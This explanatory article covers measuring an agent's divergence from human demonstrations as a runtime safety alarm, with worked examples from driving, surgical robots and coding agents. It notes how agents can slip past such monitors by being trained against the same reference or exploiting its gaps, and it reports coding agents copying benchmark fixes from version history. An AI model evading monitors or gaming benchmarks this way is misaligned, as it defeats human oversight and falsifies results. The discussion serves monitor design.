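# Measuring divergence from human demonstrations as a runtime safety signal

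## What does it mean to measure departure from human behaviour?

Divergence from human demonstrations measures how far an AI agent's behaviour departs from what people did in similar situations. It becomes a runtime safety signal when a monitor computes it while the agent is working and raises an alarm if it grows too large. The agent might be a self-driving car, a surgical robot or a program that writes software.

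Suppose engineers train a driving program in simulation, with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and a penalty of 1 for hitting something or leaving the road. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a program may well learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road, because nothing in the reward rules it out. A passenger would see within seconds that people do not drive like that, but a monitor has to detect this from numbers, and quickly. Whether behaviour that people would not produce is also a cause for concern is a separate question.

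### The human side of the comparison

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action. The rule is usually probabilistic. In a given situation, the agent might have a 90% chance of keeping going, a 9% chance of slowing down and a 1% chance of swerving. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run. Human demonstrations are trajectories of people doing the task.

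Raw demonstrations are awkward to compare with, since an agent almost never meets exactly the situation that someone recorded. So developers usually first train a model to predict what people would do, which is imitation learning. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, training adjusts the model until it gives the recorded human actions as high a probability as possible. The result is itself a policy, and it gives a probability to any action in any situation, including situations nobody recorded. In its role as the yardstick for another agent, it is the reference policy. (Any other policy that people trust can play the same part.)

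The "human behaviour" used as a reference is often a small sample. Cornelisse and colleagues got a useful reference policy for driving from 30 minutes of recorded driving. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), one operator provided all the demonstrations, performing each simulated task 250 times and each task on the real robot 100 times. A monitor built on those runs might well classify a second surgeon with different habits as abnormal. A reference policy is only a model of human behaviour, and it will tend to be least accurate where the data are thin, which is also where a safety monitor is most needed.

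### Three signals, and when each is available

One way to measure human-likeness is to score a policy over many runs. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, defines human-likeness as "blending in", meaning behaviour statistically consistent with that of human drivers. The Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC), a public benchmark for simulated traffic, runs the policy 32 times from the same starting point, builds histograms of features such as speed and distance to the nearest object, and calculates how probable the one recorded human drive is under those histograms. A car on the road can't be scored this way as it drives, because there is no recording of what happens next. Passenger ratings also come too late. In *Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (2022), passengers rated whether the driver was a human or an AI only after each stretch of road had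 ended (the AI did not pass).

The likelihood of a trajectory under a model of human behaviour can be calculated without a recording of what happened next. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a reference policy that gives a probability to each of 200 short movements a simulated car could make next. Their score is the logarithm of the probability of the chosen movement. The negative of this score is the surprise, measured in nats. A movement to which the reference policy gives 90% has a surprise of about 0.1 nats; if the policy spread its probability evenly over all 200, each would have a surprise of about 5.3. The surprise of the whole trajectory is the sum over its steps. Chang and colleagues used the score in training, but a monitor can also calculate it once the agent has proposed an action, before the car moves.

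"Anomaly score" is a looser term for any number that rises as the current observation or action departs from the reference data, whether or not it involves the probability of an action. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes one for software agents built on language models. It measures how many standard deviations the model's internal activations just before a new step lie from their average in successful runs, so the reference is the agent's own behaviour rather than people's. Huang and colleagues trained a model on successful demonstrations to predict what the camera should show after a short series of commanded movements, then scored how poorly the actual image fit the prediction. This score detects problems that the commands alone do not reveal. Using the wrist camera, their monitor flagged all 20 runs in which the needle slipped in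 the robot's gripper, while two monitors that used only the robot's planned actions flagged none.

The drawback is that the image arrives after the action. On average, Huang and colleagues' alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. That may be soon enough for a slipping needle, but a car at 100 km/h travels 27 metres in that time.

Computation also takes up some of the available time. The driving model in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) produces a new plan ten times a second, so a monitor has 100 milliseconds to check each plan before the next one arrives. The monitor in *RoboMonitor* (2026) takes 180 to 200 milliseconds per observation window, which is too slow for that driving model but was fast enough for a robot packing reels. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. Timing is less of a problem for software agents because they can usually wait.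 *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a monitor that scores each proposed action before it runs and can then block it, add a warning to what the agent reads, or pause until a person approves.

### Alarm, evaluation score, training penalty

Developers can put the same quantity to quite different uses, and evidence about one use carries over only partly to another.

Cornelisse and colleagues used departure from human behaviour as a penalty in training. They froze a reference policy trained on human demonstrations and penalised the driver for its KL divergence from that policy, which is roughly the average gap between the two policies' log-probabilities. The penalised driver took 64 steps to finish a trip, against 38 for a driver trained without the penalty, and it kept larger gaps and yielded at intersections. They also used human-likeness as an evaluation score, which a developer would check before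 release. The WOSAC score rose from 0.680 to 0.725.

A runtime alarm has to be right about each individual case, and somebody has to act on it. A training penalty, by contrast, works on average, over billions of simulated steps, and the agent can trade it off against reward. An evaluation score can show that a policy is odd in general, but not that it is about to do something odd now. Training an agent against a reference policy also tends to make the agent look normal to any monitor that uses the same reference policy, whether or not the agent has become safer.

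### Unusual and dangerous are separate questions

*Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that safety and driving style are separate questions and need separate metrics. Its evaluation first discards trajectories whose style changes the safety verdict, then scores how much harder or softer the remaining driving is than a human's. Treating the two separately gives four combinations, since driving can be safe or unsafe and its style can be close to a human's or far from it.

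Human-like and safe is the ordinary case, such as the penalised driver above waiting for other cars to pass.

The monitor exists to catch behaviour that is both unlike people's and dangerous. Cornelisse and colleagues' driver without the human penalty drove very fast and threaded narrow gaps. It was at fault for a collision in 2.1% of test scenarios, compared with 0.6% with the penalty. Its collisions were also more severe, with 23.3% involving a change of speed at impact of more than 15 mph, compared with 2.0% with the penalty.

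False alarms come from behaviour that is unlike people's but harmless. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. The move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. The professional player Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, explains that this was AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that a human player would choose it. That is a surprise of 9.2 nats, so a monitor with a threshold of 9 would have stopped the move. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that commentators first took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be decisive. In driving, departing from human behaviour can even be the goal. *Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in police-reportable crashes at a rate 68% lower than human drivers in the same areas and years. Surprise doesn't measure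 the direction of a departure, so a car that leaves much more room than people do can score as high as one that leaves much less.

Even a perfect comparison with people would miss behaviour that is both human-like and dangerous. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, counts 11,288 deaths in speeding-related crashes in 2024, 29% of all road deaths. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2024 Data* (2026) puts deaths from alcohol-impaired driving at 11,904, or 30% (some crashes presumably involve both). Careful selection of the demonstrations can keep some of this behaviour out of the reference policy, but not all danger comes from bad habits. *DriveDPO* (2025), a training method for driving models, searches for trajectories that are close to the human path but still score badly on safety. For example, a small sideways shift can make a car hit a parked vehicle it would otherwise have passed.

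So the signal is useful only if behaviour unlike people's accounts for most of the danger and includes little that is harmless. Neither condition is true by definition, and both could hold for one kind of agent but not for another.

### Why it might work

The main attraction of a monitor built on normal behaviour is that nobody has to list in advance what could go wrong. The usual alternative is a guardrail with written rules, but Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, note that rules keep a robot safe only from the hazards they cover. Someone must already have thought, for example, that a hammer could be used as a weapon. Huang and colleagues built their monitor without any examples of failure, then tested it on twenty kinds of failure, including dropped needles and blood obscuring the camera.

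Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe some coding agents on a benchmark that looked up the official fix in the project's version history and copied it. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, called the lookup "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report of the issue. Comparing the actions of different agents made the lookups stand out, although they were only 2% of one agent's actions. The comparison was between agents, not with people, and Zhong and colleagues leave the verdict to a human reviewer because "not every distributional anomaly is misbehavior."

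The other argument is that there are disasters people do not cause. Suppose people doing some job would cause a certain catastrophe in one run out of a million. If the agent never gives any trajectory more than 100 times the probability that people give it, its chance of causing the catastrophe is at most 100 in a million. This holds even if nobody knows what the catastrophe is. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a related bound for an imitator that learns while it acts. If an event would have been unlikely with the human demonstrator in charge, its probability under the imitator is also bounded. The imitator acts only to the extent that all its plausible models of the demonstrator agree, and otherwise asks for help. In a toy version with easily offended clients, it asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of the 20 trials.

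This argument is more reassuring the rarer the event is among people. It doesn't help with drunk driving, which is common among people, but it looks much better for something like an agent disabling its own oversight. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the humans need to be trustworthy only about the particular outcomes to be avoided. They also raise what is probably the most serious problem with the argument, which is that in practice the agent is compared with a model of people. In a new situation, the model has to assign some probability to actions people would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. A capable agent can exploit that.

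### Counting hits and false alarms

Whether the signal picks out danger is, in the end, a matter of counting. Huang and colleagues' test of the wrist-camera monitor gave these numbers:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 306 | 14 | 320 |
| Successful runs | 2 | 78 | 80 |

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, here 306 of 320, or 95.6%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 2 of 80, or 2.5%. The averages over four training runs with different random seeds were a little worse, at 93.4% and 4.7%. "Bad" here means that the task failed, as in most robot studies, though a failed task is not always dangerous.

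The share of failures a monitor catches means little without the share of good runs it flags, and vice versa. On a sorting task in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), one monitor caught 93% of the failures but also flagged 80% of the good runs. Another flagged only 14% of the good runs but caught 9% of the failures, which is slightly worse than flagging runs at random.

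Both rates also depend on the alarm threshold, because a monitor with a lower threshold flags more good and bad cases alike. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so chance is 50% and a perfect detector reaches 100%. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), every monitor reached 100% on one set of simulated tasks. On a physical robot handling cups, the best monitor reached 70%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 90%, so the data from 14 failures do not quite rule out chance. That monitor caught eight of the 14 failures and raised one false alarm.

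None of these measures gives the share of alarms that are real, because that share also depends on the base rate, meaning how common dangerous cases are among everything the monitor watches. In Huang and colleagues' test, four in five runs were failures, a far higher rate than any hospital would accept from a robot in use.

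## How is the departure computed?

To turn human demonstrations into an alarm, engineers fit a model to the demonstrations, use it to score each moment of a run, combine the scores over time and compare the result with a threshold. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built monitors of this kind for robot arms and compared nine scores. Each step involves choices, and the same behaviour can raise an alarm under one reasonable choice but not under another.

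### One amber light

Suppose a traffic light turns amber. People brake with probability 0.90, coast with probability 0.09 and accelerate with probability 0.01. The agent brakes with probability 0.60, coasts with probability 0.10 and accelerates with probability 0.30.

If the agent accelerates, the surprise is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. Coasting would have scored 2.4 and braking 0.1. The calculation doesn't use the agent's own probabilities, so people other than the agent's developer can do it even if they don't know them. The drawback is that the score depends on which action the agent happens to take. This agent brakes at 60% of amber lights, and each time it does, its score is as low as a careful driver's.

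KL divergence takes account of everything the agent might have done. For each action $a$, the monitor divides the agent's probability $p(a)$ by the reference policy's probability $q(a)$. This is the likelihood ratio. The monitor then averages the logarithms of these ratios, weighting each by how often the agent takes the action:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent},\text{human})=\sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

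Braking contributes −0.24, coasting 0.01 and accelerating 1.02, for a total of 0.79 nats. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives KL(human, agent), which is only 0.32 nats.

Two other measures give the same answer in both directions. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each policy with the midpoint between them, $m(a)=\frac{1}{2}(p(a)+q(a))$:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent},m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{human},m)$$

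At the amber light it is 0.10 nats. The squared Hellinger distance works with square roots of probabilities:

$$H^2=\tfrac12\sum_a\left(\sqrt{p(a)}-\sqrt{q(a)}\right)^2$$

This comes to 0.12. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used both measures to compare agents with a trusted policy. (What they call the Hellinger distance is this squared version. Textbooks usually take the square root, which here is 0.34.)

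The measures differ most in how they treat very rare actions. In the table below, the second column of numbers shows how the measures change if people accelerate at only one in 10,000 amber lights and brake correspondingly more often, while the agent's behavior stays the same.

| | People accelerate 1 time in 100 | People accelerate 1 time in 10,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise of one acceleration | 4.6 | 9.2 | none |
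| KL(agent, human) | 0.79 | 2.16 | none |
| KL(human, agent) | 0.32 | 0.37 | none |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1 |

### Which policy comes first

KL(agent, human) nearly triples, while KL(human, agent) hardly moves, because the first weights the logarithm for accelerating by how often the agent accelerates (0.30) and the second by how often people do, which is almost never. So a monitor meant to react to acts people almost never do should use KL(agent, human). Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger are steadier, since no single action can make them infinite, but they barely distinguish something people do rarely from something they never do.

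An overcautious agent that brakes at every amber light has a KL(agent, human) of only 0.11 nats. Its KL(human, agent) is infinite, because people sometimes coast and this agent never does. An infinite score is a poor safety signal here, since the agent differs from people only in being more cautious.

Unfortunately, the usual way of fitting the reference model works in the human-first direction. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) gives the standard derivation, which shows that making the recorded data as likely as possible amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model. Training therefore penalises a model heavily for leaving out something people did, and only lightly for including something they didn't do. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives an example in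 which the best-fitting bell curve peaks at a point that is highly untypical of the data. Similarly, if half of drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a reference policy that could only represent one bell curve of steering angles would give the highest density to driving straight into it.

### Actions and situations

A developer can also compare the situations that the agent and people end up in, as well as their actions in one situation. A policy's occupancy measure is how often the policy visits each situation (or each pair of situation and action), and the same formulas apply to occupancy measures.

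Comparing actions step by step and comparing occupancy measures can give very different results. Suppose that at a fork people take the motorway half the time and a street past a school the other half. The agent always takes the street, but otherwise drives exactly as people do. Over a run of 1,000 steps, its actions depart from people's at a single step, by 0.69 nats, or an average of 0.0007 per step. But it spends about twice as much time near the school as people do, and the KL divergence between the occupancy measures is close to 0.69. Estimating an occupancy measure takes many runs, though, so it is better suited to evaluation before release than to a runtime alarm.

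During a run, a monitor can use several methods to score how unfamiliar the current situation is. A situation unlike the training data is usually called out-of-distribution.

A density model estimates how thickly the training data cluster around any given point. A common choice is a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns data into random noise by a reversible transformation. If $x$ is an observation and $z$ the noise it turns into, then

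$$\ln p(x)=\ln p_{\text{noise}}(z)+\ln\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is highest when $z$ lies at the centre of the noise distribution. The second corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. The anomaly score is $-\ln p(x)$. Unlike surprise, which has the same formula, the score can be negative, because $p(x)$ is a density rather than a probability and can be greater than 1.

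The stretching term is hard to estimate when $x$ has many dimensions. Xu and colleagues therefore introduced a score that uses only the squared length of $z$. On one simulated task, this score took 0.04 seconds per step to compute, while a score that samples 256 possible plans at every step took 1.45 seconds.

Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance from the current observation to the closest one in the demonstrations, without estimating a density. One score in Xu and colleagues' comparison saves time by grouping the demonstrations into 64 clusters and measuring the distance to the nearest cluster centre. How well these methods work depends on the features in which the monitor measures distance. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect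 pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance, because the training task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats. In larger models, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But Li and colleagues needed examples of the unfamiliar images to identify those features, and a monitor for unforeseen dangers doesn't have such examples.

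Random network distillation uses two neural networks with random starting weights. One stays frozen, and engineers train the other to reproduce its output on the demonstrations. The score is the squared difference between the two outputs:

$$\left\|f_{\text{frozen}}(x)-f_{\text{trained}}(x)\right\|^2$$

Training makes the difference small only near the demonstrations, so it tends to be large elsewhere. Here $x$ can include the robot's planned actions as well as its camera images.

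### From single steps to a whole run

Human behaviour has some surprise too. It averages 0.36 nats per amber light, so a normal driver accumulates about 36 nats over 100 lights. An alarm with a fixed threshold on the sum would eventually go off for everyone.

Averaging the score over all steps removes the effect of run length, but it can hide a single dangerous act. A driver who brakes at 99 lights and accelerates through one averages 0.15 nats, less than half the normal human figure. The highest score in the run would reveal the acceleration, but it also tends to grow with the length of the run. If each light is independent, 63% of human drivers would accelerate at least once in 100 lights.

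Pan and colleagues tried the mean distance over a run and the range (the highest distance minus the lowest). Neither was better on every task. This is roughly what one would expect, since the mean is better at detecting an agent that behaves slightly oddly throughout a run, while the range is better at detecting brief but very odd behavior.

If the monitor knows the agent's probabilities, it can add up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios instead. On average, this sum rises by 0.79 per light for the agent in the example and falls by 0.32 for a human driver, where 0.79 and 0.32 are the two KL divergences. After ten lights the agent's sum averages about 7.9. If the odds were even at the start, that corresponds to odds of about 2,600 to 1 that the agent is driving rather than a person. The sum distinguishes the two efficiently, but a harmless habit repeated often enough would produce the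 same odds.

### Where to put the threshold

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past normal runs. In its simplest form, an engineer takes 99 successful runs, notes the highest score in each and sets the threshold at the 95th lowest of these scores. If a new successful run is like the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, however the scores are distributed. With fewer than 19 past runs, no threshold can guarantee a false positive rate of 5%, since even the highest past score is too low.

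Calibrating on whole runs is important because a 5% false positive rate at each step would cause at least one false alarm in 99% of good 100-step runs, if the steps were independent.

Xu and colleagues vary the threshold during the run because some stages of a task normally give higher scores than others. They split the successful runs into two groups and average the first group's scores at each moment. For each run in the second group, they find the largest deviation from this average curve, then set the margin above the curve wide enough to cover 95% of these deviations. A new successful run should then stay below the threshold throughout with a probability of at least 95%.

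This guarantee covers only the false positive rate. A monitor that produced random numbers could have the same guarantee, and it would catch about 5% of failures.

The guarantee also depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. When Xu and colleagues gave their robots a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, some monitors with thresholds calibrated in the old conditions flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Recalibrating in the new conditions avoids the mismatch but requires collecting successful runs there first. Retraining the agent can also make new runs differ from the calibration runs.

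Xu and colleagues calibrated on successful runs of the robot itself. If engineers instead used human runs to calibrate a monitor that compares an agent with people, the guarantee would be that the monitor flags at most 5% of human runs. The guarantee would not limit false alarms about the agent.

### Unfamiliar data can get high likelihoods

All this assumes that the reference model gives low probability or density to unfamiliar things. Density models sometimes do the opposite.

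Nalisnick and colleagues trained a normalizing flow on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The flow rated the house numbers as more likely than new photographs of animals and vehicles. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the animals and vehicles 3.46, where lower means more likely. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture. An alarm for unlikely pictures would therefore flag the familiar kind first. Two other types of density model made the same mistake. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not rate animals and vehicles as more likely.

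Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows mostly learn that neighbouring pixels have similar colours, which is true of nearly all photographs and especially of simple ones with large smooth patches. Detection improved when they trained flows on features from an image-recognition network instead of raw pixels. The AUROC was 73% for telling house numbers from animals and vehicles, and close to 100% for flows trained on house numbers or on faces. Kirichenko et al. also proved that, for any model with a bounded density and any chosen set of points outside the training data, there is another model that matches the first on every training example but gives the chosen points as high a density as one likes. A good fit to the demonstrations therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will give low density to anything else.

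*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) offers a different explanation, which is that in high dimensions the points with the highest density can be ones that almost never occur. In the amber-light example, the most likely single outcome of 100 lights is braking at all 100, which has a total surprise of 10.5 nats against a normal 36. Yet people would produce that outcome only once in about 38,000 runs. This fits the observation in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) that density models don't generate the simple images from outside the training data that they rate so highly. The 2019 paper proposed flagging unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. That makes sense for finding strange pictures, but as a safety alarm it would flag the driver who always brakes.

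Better models would not remove the problem entirely. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even the true density depends on how the data are described. For example, a monitor could describe a car's motion by its speed or by its kinetic energy, which contain the same information for a car of known mass. Suppose the density over speeds is twice as high at 40 metres per second as at 10. The density over energies is then only half as high at the faster speed, because equal steps in speed cover four times as much energy there. The slower car would therefore be rated more unusual if the monitor used speed, and the faster car if it used energy. The likelihood ratio and KL divergence don't have this problem, because changing the description multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

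How much this should worry someone building a monitor depends mainly on the input. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) tested flows on 47 datasets of ordinary tables, most with fewer than 100 columns. The flow had an average AUROC of 85.8%, the best of the 14 methods. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the tables having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between them. Their definition of the failure is fairly lenient, since it requires the flow to do clearly worse than most other methods. On one dataset the flow scored below chance, which would make it useless as an alarm, but this didn't count as a failure because most of the other methods also scored below chance.

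A driving monitor that reads a few dozen numbers, such as speeds and gaps, is probably closer to these tables than to photographs. Camera-based monitors are less safe from the failure seen with photographs, because their inputs are much larger. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on real robots, the observations had up to 6,732 dimensions even after a neural network had reduced the images to features. Nalisnick and colleagues' results partly support Xu and colleagues' decision to leave out the stretching term, because that term accounted for the high likelihood of the house numbers, but flows in which the term is constant also failed.

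Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, still describe likelihoods as unreliable for images. They propose instead testing whether the components of the noise $z$ look like independent draws from a standard bell curve, as they should for familiar data. Their monitor checks the shape of the distribution and looks for patterns among the components. An unfamiliar picture can fail this test even when its likelihood is high. The method needs no unfamiliar examples, and calibration on familiar data bounds its false positive rate.

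### The reference policy can be too sure of itself

Scores for actions have a problem of their own. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, a cloned policy often predicts a bell curve with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. If the agent's own bell curve has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent},\text{reference})=\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12$$

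If the agent steers one degree to the left of the reference policy on average, and both have a standard deviation of one degree, the divergence is 0.5 nats. If the reference policy's standard deviation is a tenth of a degree instead, the divergence is 97 nats, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that this happens to cloned policies in practice. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the predicted variance was small near the demonstrations and fell to almost zero away from them. It should have grown there, because the policy has the least data in those regions. Maximum-likelihood training rewards a good fit at the demonstrations but does not require the policy to be uncertain elsewhere.

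A Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, solved the problem. Setting a minimum variance didn't, and neither did combining several networks. In a test on the door task where only the variance estimates differed, agents trained with the Gaussian process succeeded almost every time, while those trained with the other estimates never succeeded more than 20% of the time. These experiments used a training penalty, but an alarm that used the same formula would presumably have the same problem. In unfamiliar situations, it would give very high scores to almost any action except the reference policy's own poor guess. Cohen and colleagues warned about the opposite error, in which the model of people gives too much probability to things they would never do. A monitor could make both errors, in different situations.

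One response is to scale the allowed departure to how much people vary. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, require a robot's action to stay within a fixed number of standard deviations of the average human action. They calculate the standard deviation of human actions separately for each situation. When people hung up a decorative knot, for instance, they picked it up in much the same way each time but were inconsistent in the steps that needed high precision. This limit makes sense for training, because the robot can learn to do better than people where people are unreliable. But an alarm that used it would be most permissive where precision matters most. There are also no human data for situations that only the robot reaches. Zhao and colleagues rely there on a bell curve fitted to the data they have, and its width may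 be wrong for the reasons Rudner and colleagues found.

Even when a reference policy estimates its uncertainty accurately, the action score can fail to separate sensible actions from reckless ones. If the demonstrations reveal little about a new situation, the policy will give many actions about the same probability, and the monitor has to fall back on scoring how unfamiliar the situation is.

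## Do human-likeness scores for self-driving cars track safety?

Driving is a good domain for checking whether closeness to human behaviour goes with safety, because researchers have large recordings of people driving and can count collisions both in simulation and on the road. The realism score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a widely used measure of human-likeness, separates terrible policies from decent ones fairly well. But among decent policies, the most human-like is often not the safest, and in some scenes a policy scores lower because it doesn't crash.

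### How the Waymo score works

Waymo set up the challenge to judge simulated traffic. A company that tests a driving program in simulation needs other cars, cyclists and pedestrians that respond to the program. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain that replayed recordings make other drivers look too aggressive, because a replayed car never brakes or swerves in response to the program. Cars that follow simple rules are too accommodating. The researchers wanted something in between, so they defined realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, including distracted drivers, whom a driving program must handle. For the driving program itself, they list different goals: safety, comfort and progress.

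Each scene starts with about one second of recorded traffic. The policy then drives the next eight seconds 32 times, at ten steps a second. The scoring program measures nine features. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration, and their equivalents for turning), three describe other road users (distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether a collision happened), and two describe the road (distance to its edge, and whether the vehicle left it).

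For each feature, the program pools the values from all runs and steps into a histogram, then looks up what the recorded person did. If $q(x_t)$ is the share of the histogram in the bin that contains the person's value at step $t$, the likelihood for that feature over $T$ steps is

$$m=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q(x_t)\right)$$

So $-\ln m$ is the average surprise of the human drive, given how the agent behaves. If the histogram gives the person's speed a probability of 0.5 at half the steps and 0.1 at the other half, the average surprise is 1.5 nats and $m$ is 0.22. The final score is a weighted average of the nine likelihoods.

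Even a perfect copy of the recorded drive doesn't score 1. A car that pulls away from a standstill passes through many speeds in eight seconds, so a histogram of its speeds gives each one only a small probability. In the 2023 challenge, 32 copies of each recorded drive scored 0.722. The best entry scored 0.645, and a car that kept its initial speed and direction scored 0.287.

A runtime monitor fits a model to people and scores the agent. The Waymo score does the reverse, which corresponds to the human-first direction of the KL divergence, so it drops very little when an agent occasionally does something no person would do. Suppose a car drives exactly like the recorded person in 31 of 32 runs and crashes in the other. The collision histogram gives "no collision" a probability of 31/32. Even if the collision feature makes up a quarter of the total score, the crash lowers the score by less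 than 0.01 through that feature. On the road, a car that crashed in one of every 32 eight-second stretches would crash about 14 times an hour.

In 2023, collisions and road departures each had twice the weight of any other feature, and together they made up 36% of the total. In the version that Cornelisse examined, they have 25% each. When the recorded person didn't crash, the collision likelihood is essentially the share of runs in which the agent didn't crash either. Half of the "realism" score is therefore close to a direct measurement of safety. Some correlation between the score and collision rates is built in, and that correlation isn't evidence that driving like a person is safe.

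### When avoiding a crash lowers the score

Cornelisse first used scenes in which the recorded drives contain no collisions or road departures. The recorded drives scored 0.820 on these and a random policy scored 0.454, so perfect imitation scores just 0.37 points higher than random movement.

Cornelisse then added artificial collisions to the recorded drives. Adding one collision to every run cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57, a drop equal to the entire collision term. Adding collisions at every time step of a single run barely changed the score. The score depends only on whether a run contains a collision, so a run with one brief scrape is penalized as much as a run with ten crashes.

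Recordings that appear to contain crashes are a more serious problem. In a random sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% contained a road departure. The recordings show ordinary driving, so Cornelisse attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors. Many of the road departures are probably errors too. For example, a map with incomplete labels can make a car entering a car park look as if it hit the edge of the road. In a scene with a false collision, a policy gets the maximum score for the collision feature only if it collides in every run.

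Cornelisse scored an imaginary "superhuman" policy that copies the recorded drives exactly but never collides or leaves the road. It got 0.72, which would put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. That position is only a rough guide, because scores vary noticeably between sets of scenes. The apparent crashes and road departures probably don't explain the whole gap between 0.82 and 0.72. With weights of 25%, they should lower the score by only about 0.05 (a quarter of 4.2% plus a quarter of 16.3%), and the 0.82 comes from a different, cleaner set of scenes. But under the formula, a policy still loses points for avoiding a crash that appears in the recording, whether or not the crash was real.

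The same thing happens with policies that researchers have actually trained. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, started with a model that imitates recorded traffic and trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards and penalties for what it does. They tried three methods:

| Further training | Realism score | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
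|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.724 | 12.4% | 15.3% |
| REINFORCE | 0.694 | 8.7% | 11.3% |
| A2C | 0.703 | 7.5% | 10.7% |
| GRPO | 0.728 | 9.3% | 12.0% |

A2C gave the lowest collision and off-road rates but scored lower on realism than the imitation model it started from. GRPO, which includes a KL penalty for moving away from that model, improved all three measures. So safety and realism can improve together, but choosing by realism alone would have favored the original model over the A2C version, which collided about 40% less often.

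Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute the lower scores of REINFORCE and A2C to their caution. Both policies concentrated on a few conservative movements, while people in the same situation do various things. This narrow range lowers a likelihood score even if the movements are all sensible, and even though predictability is presumably a good quality in a car. Montali and colleagues had already found that 32 varied runs from one model scored 11% better than 32 copies of its most likely run.

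In one scene, noise in the data made the recorded car appear to hit the road boundary. The original model left the road in 6.7% of its runs there and scored 0.700, while the GRPO version left it in 0.5% but scored lower, at 0.550. Wang, Wang and colleagues estimate from a manual review that about 6% of scenes have this kind of fault. They add that the organisers had signalled plans to revise the scoring for 2025.

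Simulated traffic can also be fairly safe without being very realistic. In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025), SUMO, a simulator whose cars follow written rules, scored only 0.653 for realism, but its cars had low collision and off-road rates in 60-second runs.

Cornelisse suggests treating collisions and road departures as hard limits and scoring human-likeness separately, based on things like when drivers yield and what gaps they accept. This seems right for testing whether human-likeness predicts safety, since a score that already includes the collision rate can't be used to test this.

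### Imitation against self-play

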